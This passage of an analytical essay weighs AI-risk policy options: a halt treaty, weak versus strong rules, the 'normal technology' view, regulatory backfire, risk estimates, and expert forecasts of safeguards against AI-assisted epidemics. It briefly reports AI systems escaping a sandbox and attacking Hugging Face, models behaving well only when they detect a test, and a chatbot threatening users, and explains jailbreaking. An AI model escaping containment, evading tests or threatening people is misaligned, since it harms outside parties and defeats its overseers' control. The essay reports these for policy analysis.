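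If the halt probably won't hold, it does no better than licensing when safety is very hard, and worse when safety is easier, because a secret developer would skip the tests that licensing requires. If safety is very hard, the warning against building superintelligence is still right, but the treaty probably wouldn't prevent it. These figures somewhat understate the value of a halt that fails late, since researchers could use the extra years to make the eventual system safer.

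The premise that a halt requires a treaty could also be wrong. The few countries able to build superintelligence could achieve a halt without one if each refused to license it until the science matured.

### Secret projects, power and lost benefits

Whether a halt would hold depends partly on how well governments could find hidden chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. At the speed assumed for the 16-chip limit, 1,000 hidden chips would finish a banned 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 12 days. The resulting model would be no larger than many that already exist, so one such violation need not be a disaster, but the same run could be far more dangerous after four or five years of secret progress in algorithms. A comment under MIRI's explanation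 of its thresholds suggests that superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP. One H100 could supply that in little more than a day, so if the comment is right, no chip limit could prevent superintelligence.

MIRI argues that even if some countries stayed outside the treaty, a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter violations. Yudkowsky and Soares add, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, that a country that understood the danger would have no reason to race. In the previous section's game, each player gained by rushing, whatever the rival did. That would no longer hold if rushing killed both players, and neither would need a fine to deter it.

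But governments would have to believe this. If a government considers extinction four times as bad as winning the race is good, it will expect to gain from cheating whenever it puts the chance of extinction below 20%. Countries whose leaders doubted the argument for the treaty would therefore be the most likely to break it.

Some critics fear that enforcing a ban for decades would require a worldwide police state. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse powers to monitor chips and researchers, but expect a greater danger without a halt, because one to ten people might then control a superintelligence. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that banning one more technology would add little to what governments already regulate. That is plausible while dangerous training requires large stocks of specialised chips. It would be much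 less plausible if home computers became powerful enough for such training, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those. The draft also gives two governments vetoes over almost everything, while the other members can only recommend amendments.

A halt would also sacrifice some of the benefits of AI. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a narrow ban could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone. Their reply addresses the loss of existing products, but not the loss of cures that only a more capable general system might find. The losses would grow the longer a halt lasted, as Bostrom's point about people who die while waiting implies.

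Scher and colleagues think that the halt might need to last for decades. One condition they suggest for ending it is a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which are problems in making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. But during the halt researchers could build that record only on weaker systems, and Yudkowsky argues that success with those may not carry over to more powerful ones. A better scientific theory of how AI systems work might let researchers predict whether it would. Without such a theory, it is hard to see what evidence would justify ending the halt.

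### What weaker rules could do in the meantime

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet, and they outline stages that begin with sharing information and tracking chips. Dickens (2026) also wants a global ban, but asks in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* whether lighter rules would reduce the risk of extinction in the meantime.

Dickens expects small direct benefits from measures short of a halt. Export controls on AI chips could slow development abroad and ease competition, and compulsory tests might catch a catastrophic problem. The indirect benefits may be larger. A standards body would settle who would oversee companies if stronger laws follow, and protected whistleblowers could reveal a warning shot that companies would rather hide. Dickens sees less value in making companies publish safety frameworks, since most leading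 ones already do, and can't see what advance notice of large training runs would achieve on its own.

Even a short delay could be enormously beneficial, though Yudkowsky is right that it would leave almost all of the danger in place. Suppose catastrophe is otherwise certain, but each year of delay gives researchers a 3% chance of finding a way to prevent it. A six-month delay would then lower the risk by about 1.5 percentage points, which would save 120 million of eight billion lives in expectation.

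Weak rules can also do harm. Politicians may decide the problem is solved, and companies that must follow their own published frameworks may write ones that require little of them. Campaigners also lose time they could have spent on a treaty. Suppose a campaign could raise a weak law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, and the law would lower the risk by one point. The expected reduction in risk is then 0.2 points. The same effort might raise the chance of a treaty by only half a point, but if the treaty would lower the risk by 60 points, the expected reduction is 0.3 points.

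The comparison changes if the weak law affects the treaty's chances. If passing the law made a treaty one percentage point more likely, the campaign for it would be worth 0.32 points and become the better choice. If passing it made a treaty one point less likely, the campaign would be worth only 0.08 points.

Nobody knows whether weak rules make strong ones more or less likely. Dickens found examples of weak rules that led to strong ones and of others that didn't. The most rigorous relevant study he found, a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues, had mixed results on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

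Campaigners disagree about tactics too. According to Astral Codex Ten, incrementalists think moderation keeps them on good terms with governments and companies, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. Dickens would rather campaign for strong rules but also supports weak ones. He points out that publicly backing a modest bill has little downside for an organisation when no stronger bill is competing with it.

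## The view that rules aimed at catastrophe add little or do harm

Dickens worried that weak rules might replace strong ones. Other critics object to strong rules as well. Some expect society to adjust to AI as it adjusted to earlier technologies, some fear that strict rules would increase the danger, and some say that nobody knows the risk well enough to justify them. These objections don't depend on one another. For example, someone with a p(doom) of 30% might oppose licensing because she expects the largest companies to write the conditions, while someone who trusts regulators completely might still refuse to act on a risk estimate he considers a guess.

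### Adjusting as the technology spreads

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for ordinary adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. After someone invents a better AI method, companies must still build products from it and people must change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around the production line. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in at most 3.5% of working hours.

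Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand proof of reliability before they trust AI with anything important, which gives regulators time to act. They added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a normal technology can still have unpredictable effects, so institutions will have to react quickly to them.

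Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker can use AI without first reorganising a company. They propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants it for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, measures that would also help against terrorists who never use AI.

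Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the internet. Early computer worms let teenagers bring down major shopping sites, yet governments didn't restrict access to computers. Software makers instead paid people to report flaws, released fixes faster and used automated tools to search their own code. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful and that government help might have reduced the harm.

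Narayanan and Kapoor oppose using export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models to limit who can obtain powerful AI, an approach they call nonproliferation. Nuclear controls work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Scher and colleagues would answer that advanced chips are one, since so few companies can make them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed, and that open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

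A delay of a few months could still be valuable. Suppose hospitals need six months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, and an open model with the same ability appears after four. If the developer gives hospitals early access and withholds the model from everyone else, hospitals can repair two-thirds of the flaws before most attackers can look for them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that tests before release could help defenders in this way. Their objection is much stronger against permanent restrictions, which they expect to become harsher as dangerous models become cheaper to build.

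The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) prompted their May essay with *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By their account, he agrees that jobs will change slowly but thinks AI's dangers emerge in ways even developers can't foresee, which could justify extraordinary rules. They call a rule extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies because of what others might do with their tools, or bypasses normal lawmaking. MIRI's treaty has at least the first two features, while a law requiring companies to report incidents has none.

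The practical weakness of resilience is that it depends on so many people. Congress must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies must improve their defences, whereas a licence binds only a few developers. In slides for a talk, Narayanan said of the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." But in the May essay, he and Kapoor call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and warn that continued neglect could force the government into the drastic measures they oppose.

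### If governments will regulate anyway

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, also expects society to cope, but his argument doesn't require AI to spread slowly. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, a November 2023 essay, he objected that many stories of AI catastrophe assume the public and governments will do little until it is too late. He expected people to demand rules as the dangers became visible, and saw President Biden's new executive order on AI safety as an early sign of this. He therefore urged people worried about AI to put less effort into bringing about regulation and more into designing it well.

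Barnett's advice is good only if strong rules are already likely, because better drafting has no effect unless governments adopt the rules. Suppose strong rules would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, a campaign could make them 5 points more likely, and better drafting could raise the reduction from 10 points to 11. The campaign would reduce expected risk by 0.5 points, however likely the rules already were. Better drafting would reduce it by 0.9 points if the rules had a 90% chance of adoption, but by only 0.2 points if they had a 20% chance.

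President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which weakens Barnett's early evidence, although Barnett could reply that the dangers weren't yet visible enough. A more serious problem is that some dangers may stay hidden until late, for example if models behave well only when they detect a test. Campaigners are also part of the social response Barnett predicts. If enough of them stopped campaigning because they expected rules anyway, the rules would become less likely.

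In 2025 Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate work throughout the economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, published that year, he and his co-founders argued that societies have little control over which technologies they eventually develop, and that full automation is inevitable. The two essays are compatible only if rules can make AI's arrival safer without preventing it.

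### What faster progress in 2026 changes

Narayanan and Kapoor meant their argument to hold however fast AI methods improve, so rapid progress alone doesn't refute it. They have accepted much of that progress. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues complained that Google hadn't released the code or the instructions, but agreed there was growing evidence that agents could do certain tasks for very long periods almost alone. Meanwhile, Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, said in November that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

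In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers in July that capabilities in programming and AI research were advancing very rapidly. He said that his framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

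This qualification is a large concession, because many people who fear a catastrophe fear exactly such a discontinuity. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion between Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize with Barnett, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, producing AI more competent than any human expert, at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought civilisation needed a plan in either case. Even on Erdil's estimate, there is a roughly one-in-five chance that the adaptation argument will stop applying within about two years.

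A different problem is that slow adoption can't protect people from a system that nobody has adopted yet, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats this as the sort of accident complex systems produce in ordinary operation. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, and that a badly behaved system would fail early tests and be redesigned. In this case, the test itself harmed an outside company. The attack wasn't a catastrophe, so it doesn't show that resilience fails against larger dangers.

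### How strict rules could backfire

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting access to AI could make catastrophes more likely. Critics have proposed several ways this might happen, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Large companies could get the regulator to serve their interests, which is called regulatory capture. Regulators need information that only the industry has, and companies care more than anyone else about the details of a rule. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Large AI companies might favour rules with high fixed costs because these burden smaller competitors more. A $10 million compliance bill would be 0.1% of a large company's $10 billion revenue, but half of a smaller competitor's $20 million.

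A rule can favour large companies even when they have not captured the regulator, and the European Union's data protection law offers some evidence of this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after enforcement began in 2018. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

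Companies can influence policy through their ties to academics even where no regulator exists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a finding that most computer science academics have at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. These ties also make it harder for a regulator to recruit independent experts. Lawmakers can protect newcomers by exempting systems below a certain training cost. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds as crude but workable until governments can evaluate systems properly.

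Strict rules could also leave society dependent on a few models. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when worms could spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Suppose each model has an independent 10% chance of a disastrous flaw. If everyone uses the same model, the chance that everything fails is 10%. If users are divided equally among ten models, that chance falls to one in ten billion, although there is a 65% chance that at least one model fails.

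Having ten models instead of one is safer if society can survive the failure of a tenth of its systems, but far more dangerous if one flawed model could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this conflict, saying that open models increase resilience against ordinary dangers but could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

Power could also become concentrated in governments, because a licensing authority can decide which models people may use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying example of such control. But the government didn't need a licensing law to do this, so rejecting such a law wouldn't remove the danger.

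Researchers might move to countries with weaker rules. The closest good evidence comes from human embryonic stem cells. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on them, and Furman, Murray and Stern estimated in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) that American output then fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in roughly the first two years. American scientists at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners contributed to the recovery. Researchers found ways around the funding limit, but it was much milder than a ban, and those who worked with foreign partners didn't necessarily move abroad.

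Also, relocation would increase the danger only if the new host country were less careful. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will compete by neglecting safety, because a country with lax rules suffers most of the resulting accidents itself. That reasoning is plausible for a faulty medical device but doesn't apply to a catastrophe that crosses borders.

Finally, restrictions could take useful tools away from defenders. If developers train models to refuse to look for software flaws, hospitals lose a way to find flaws in their own systems, while a determined attacker can use a different model. The most direct evidence comes from the attack on Hugging Face. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company couldn't use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations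 to develop open security tools.

This was one incident, and the report doesn't attribute the lack of access to a law. A law that made every developer block such requests could leave more victims in the same position, but one that guaranteed vetted defenders access could have helped Hugging Face. The incident is therefore a good argument for exceptions in any rule on dangerous capabilities, but a weaker one against having rules at all.

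### Whether guesses can justify costly rules

Even a well-designed rule has drawbacks, and its supporters have to show that its benefits outweigh them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that estimates of existential risk can't show this. Astronomers can use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases to supply a base rate, and no reliable theory predicts how AI and its governance will develop.

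Estimates of catastrophic AI risk rest on judgment, and those judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds.

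A forecaster's record on other questions can't settle who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerated estimates of tiny risks. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never reports less than a minimum of ε, here 1%.

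If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G disagree on only a fraction ε of events. When the true probability is *p*, G's expected score on such an event is worse by (ε − *p*)², which averages ε²/3. Across all events, G's average disadvantage is therefore

ε × ε²/3 = ε³/3,

or about 3 in 10 million. Luck typically changes the score for one event by about 0.3, so it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that F is better. Yet G overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

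Narayanan and Kapoor suspect published estimates of catastrophic AI risk are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and those who fear catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score, a method for grading forecasts, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens. In their view, this encourages unsure forecasters to choose a number near the top of their range.

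A high risk estimate need not be a mistake, though. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 10% should report an overall risk of about 1%. That is far above the one-in-a-million figure she thinks most likely, but it is the right figure for calculating expected harm.

The choice of risk estimate matters a great deal for policy, since a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be reckless to restrict AI development when nobody can show which figure is closer to the truth. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on open models would take something useful from people who may see no reason to believe in the danger.

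One reader commented beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. They want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk were high. This objection is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, but a person whose life a developer puts at risk could equally demand that the developer justify itself.

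A government that doesn't use explicit probabilities still has to judge how much a rule would reduce risk. Suppose a licensing scheme costs $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The scheme is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is assuming that the reduction would be smaller.

### When waiting for evidence delays it

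Casper and colleagues respond to the broader view that governments should have strong evidence before they impose demanding rules on AI. They attribute this view to politicians, investors and academics, including Narayanan and Kapoor. Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that waiting for it can stop it from appearing. Companies control much of the information. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers commonly warn companies against putting dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers might use the documents in court.

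Casper and colleagues' main precedents are tobacco and fossil fuels. A cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". In both cases, they argue, industry interests promoted biased research and public doubt, which delayed regulation until long after it was needed. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

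These cases show that companies can demand proof in order to stall, but not that everyone who demands proof is stalling. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the feared harm was real. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a counterexample. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, yet encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect because researchers had linked smoking to many deaths by 1965, while nobody has comparable data on an AI catastrophe.

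The stronger part of the reply rests on a distinction between two kinds of rules and doesn't depend on history. Substantive rules, as Casper and colleagues define them, limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is no reason to postpone collecting the facts.

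They propose 15 evidence-seeking policies, which fall roughly into five groups:

- To find out what exists, governments would set up AI institutes and a register of frontier systems, including those that companies use only internally. Developers would report basic facts about each system and the computing power they use.
- To find out how dangerous a system might be, developers would assess it themselves, pay for an independent assessment and publish a plan for reducing the risks.
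- Developers would document their security measures and any procedures for shutting systems down.
- After release, developers would monitor how people used their systems, report serious incidents and label AI-generated content.
- To keep the paperwork honest, the public would see edited versions and regulators would see everything. Courts could compare one developer's documents with another's, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

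By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, and the United Kingdom only one. None of the seven jurisdictions examined let courts compare developers' documents.

Casper and colleagues expect documentation to improve behaviour as well as knowledge, because a developer will take more care if a court may later read what it knew. They respond to the complaint that the duties are too burdensome by saying that leading developers have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones. Others fear that the information will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence-based policy should work this way.

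Narayanan and Kapoor support much of this programme. They favour transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and legal protection for researchers, however AI develops. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that they oppose only safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The main disagreement is over licences, limits on open models and bans.

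It is quite consistent to reject a strict rule and still want the evidence. Suppose a strict rule costs 3 units and prevents a loss of 100 if AI is dangerous. Adopting it now is worthwhile only if the chance that AI is dangerous exceeds 3%. Suppose also that a reporting rule costs 0.1 and, if AI is dangerous, has a 50% chance of revealing this early enough for the strict rule to work. If *p* is the chance that AI is dangerous, the reporting rule is worthwhile when

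p × 50% × (100 − 3) > 0.1,

or when *p* is above about 0.2%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should therefore oppose the strict rule for now but support the reporting rule.

This works only if the evidence arrives in time. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, as Yudkowsky fears, the reporting rule achieves nothing, and governments have to decide on the strict rule using the evidence they already have.

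## How much experts think safeguards would lower the risk

The last example assumed that a strict rule would prevent the whole loss, but real safeguards would prevent only part of it. To judge how much, researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk with and without safeguards. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute did this for one kind of disaster, a human-caused epidemic, and specified the safeguards. Saeri and colleagues did it for 24 kinds of AI risk in their Delphi study, but let each expert imagine the safeguards.

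### An epidemic with and without safeguards

The epidemic estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. More than half of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, gained various abilities.

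The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that an LLM could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The institute also asked experts about safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 1.25% a year, or about one every 80 years. When the experts assumed that AI companies protected their models against misuse and that the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders, the median fell to 0.4%, or about one every 250 years. The safeguards therefore removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the original risk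 of 0.3%.

The gap between two medians can differ from the reduction in risk that a typical expert expects from the safeguards, because each median may come from a different expert. Suppose one expert thinks safeguards would lower the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, another from 1.25% to 1.2%, and a third from 3% to 0.3%. The median falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the study, yet two of the three experts think the safeguards would barely help.

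### How the safeguards would work

To protect their models, companies would make them harder to jailbreak, which means tricking a model into answering a request it should refuse. They would also have to keep the weights of the most capable models private. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and someone with a copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Protection against jailbreaking would achieve little if people could freely download an equally capable model.

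Screening DNA orders comes at a later stage in making a weapon. Companies sell DNA made to order, and a buyer with the right skills can use it to build a virus without a live sample. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes two checks. The supplier first compares the order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens. If it finds a match, it checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the sequence, as vaccine researchers often do.

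IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. Partial screening can help because attackers who don't know which suppliers screen may be afraid to order from any of them. But the experts assumed that the major economies would legally require screening, whereas *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that US screening was largely voluntary for decades.

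Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* that AI design tools may produce sequences that screening against known pathogens is less likely to catch. They still consider screening essential, but no longer enough on its own.

The institute's summary gives only the combined effect of the safeguards, which very different individual effects could produce. If each safeguard independently removed two-thirds of the risk added by AI, one-ninth of that added risk would remain, and the total risk would be about 0.4%. In that case, either safeguard alone would lower the total to about 0.6%. But the total would also be about 0.4% if one safeguard removed nine-tenths of the added risk and the other did nothing. A government that could get only one safeguard adopted would need to know which case was closer to the truth.

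The safeguards probably aren't independent either. Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could help an attacker get around DNA screening, in which case a jailbroken model would weaken both safeguards. Screening could also stop some attackers who never use AI, which would reduce the original 0.3%. A final figure of 0.4% might then consist of 0.2% from attacks without AI and 0.2% from attacks with it, so AI would still double the risk.

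### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody can check the 0.4% directly, but later events have tested some of the beliefs behind it. The experts badly underestimated the pace of AI. Most expected no model to match the top virologists until after 2030, but by April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, had found that OpenAI's o3 already did.

If the experts stood by their earlier answers, this result should have moved their estimates from 0.3% towards 1.5%. The institute planned to survey them again to find out whether it had. Meanwhile it put a similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. This survey took place after o3's result was public, and an outbreak now counted if it caused either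 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%.

This suggests that people may not react to an event as others predicted when it was hypothetical, but it doesn't prove that anyone failed to update, because the two panels were different. The first panel also had to imagine the virology result arriving years earlier than most of them expected, so some of the rise to 1.5% may reflect faster AI progress in general rather than the danger of this one ability.

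The institute also used the second survey to compare forecasts with an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, had randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and given them eight weeks in a laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several LLMs from summer 2025, including some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three.

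| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| **Median of all forecasters** | 12% | 27% |
| **Median superforecaster** | 8% | 16% |
| **Median virologist** | 30% | 40% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst predictions. The panels were small, though, so the differences between them could be due to chance. The trial was also small. If its two groups were about equal in size, only about five people succeeded without LLMs and four with them, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from LLMs.

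After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Experts had therefore underestimated how well models would do on a written test and overestimated how much they would help in a laboratory. These errors cast doubt on the first study's 1.5% estimate, because a model can apparently pass the virology test without helping a novice much in the laboratory. They matter less for its 1.25% estimate, because that scenario assumed that AI had already given non-experts the practical ability. When Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine that half of the novices in a future trial completed the core tasks, the median estimate was 1.3%, very close to that 1.25%.

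But in mid-2025 only about one novice in 20 could complete the tasks, with or without an LLM, so those models added little danger that safeguards would have removed. The forecasters expected success with LLMs to rise to just 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those predictions could be far too low, since the first panel badly misjudged the pace of AI. The models available in late 2026 are also much stronger than those in the trial.

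In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) breaks the risk into steps, estimating how many people have relevant training, what share could make a virus, how many of those would get past the authorities, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. Righetti estimates that without new safeguards, the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI let another 10% of science and engineering graduates make viruses as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks.

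This is close to the institute's figures, but the two sets of estimates aren't fully independent, because Righetti drew partly on a forecasting survey that the institute helped run. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is also very wide, from 0.15% to 13%, so the top is more than 80 times the bottom. The institute's experts thought safeguards would cut the risk by a factor of three. A government could be much more wrong about the size of the risk than about how much safeguards would reduce it.

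Who should make such estimates is also unclear. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, treats as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully judge how much an LLM's abilities would help with a particular step of, for example, a cyberattack. The wet-lab results favour superforecasters over virologists, but one trial can't settle the matter, and it didn't test the estimated fall from 1.25% to 0.4%. Once models give novices real help, a trial could measure part of that fall directly by adding a third group whose models had all their safeguards.

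### Twenty-four risks with and without mitigations

The Delphi study covered many more risks in much less detail. From September to November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about harms over the next five years. Each expert rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. To rate a risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or harms not measured in deaths or money, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

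Under "business as usual", organisations and governments would keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The average probability of catastrophe changed as follows for five of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
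| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether through misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people. Misalignment covers AI systems that act against human goals or values.

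None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. The experts evidently thought practical measures would help a good deal but still leave an unacceptable danger.

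The figures shouldn't be combined into one overall risk, because the risks overlap. A single attack with a biological weapon designed by AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between developers could be why the attacker had such a capable model. Before mitigations, 18 of the risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% only if those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer it.

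The proportional falls were smaller than in the epidemic study, where the risk fell by 68%. One likely reason is that the biologists considered measures designed for one particular attack. Saeri and colleagues put biological attacks in the same category as malware and autonomous weapons, which DNA screening does nothing to prevent. The biologists could also assume the safeguards were in force, while the Delphi panelists each had to guess what governments and companies would consider pragmatic.

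### What the difference between two answers can show

The Delphi results are hard to use for policy because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, experts may have imagined different policies when they estimated the effect of pragmatic mitigations. The researchers kept the description of these mitigations short because they worried that details, such as a share of GDP, would influence the answers. Suppose one expert imagines compulsory licensing and expects it to lower a risk from 20% to 4%, while another imagines voluntary guidelines and expects a fall from 20% to 18%. The average fall is nine percentage points, which neither expert expects from the policy they imagined.

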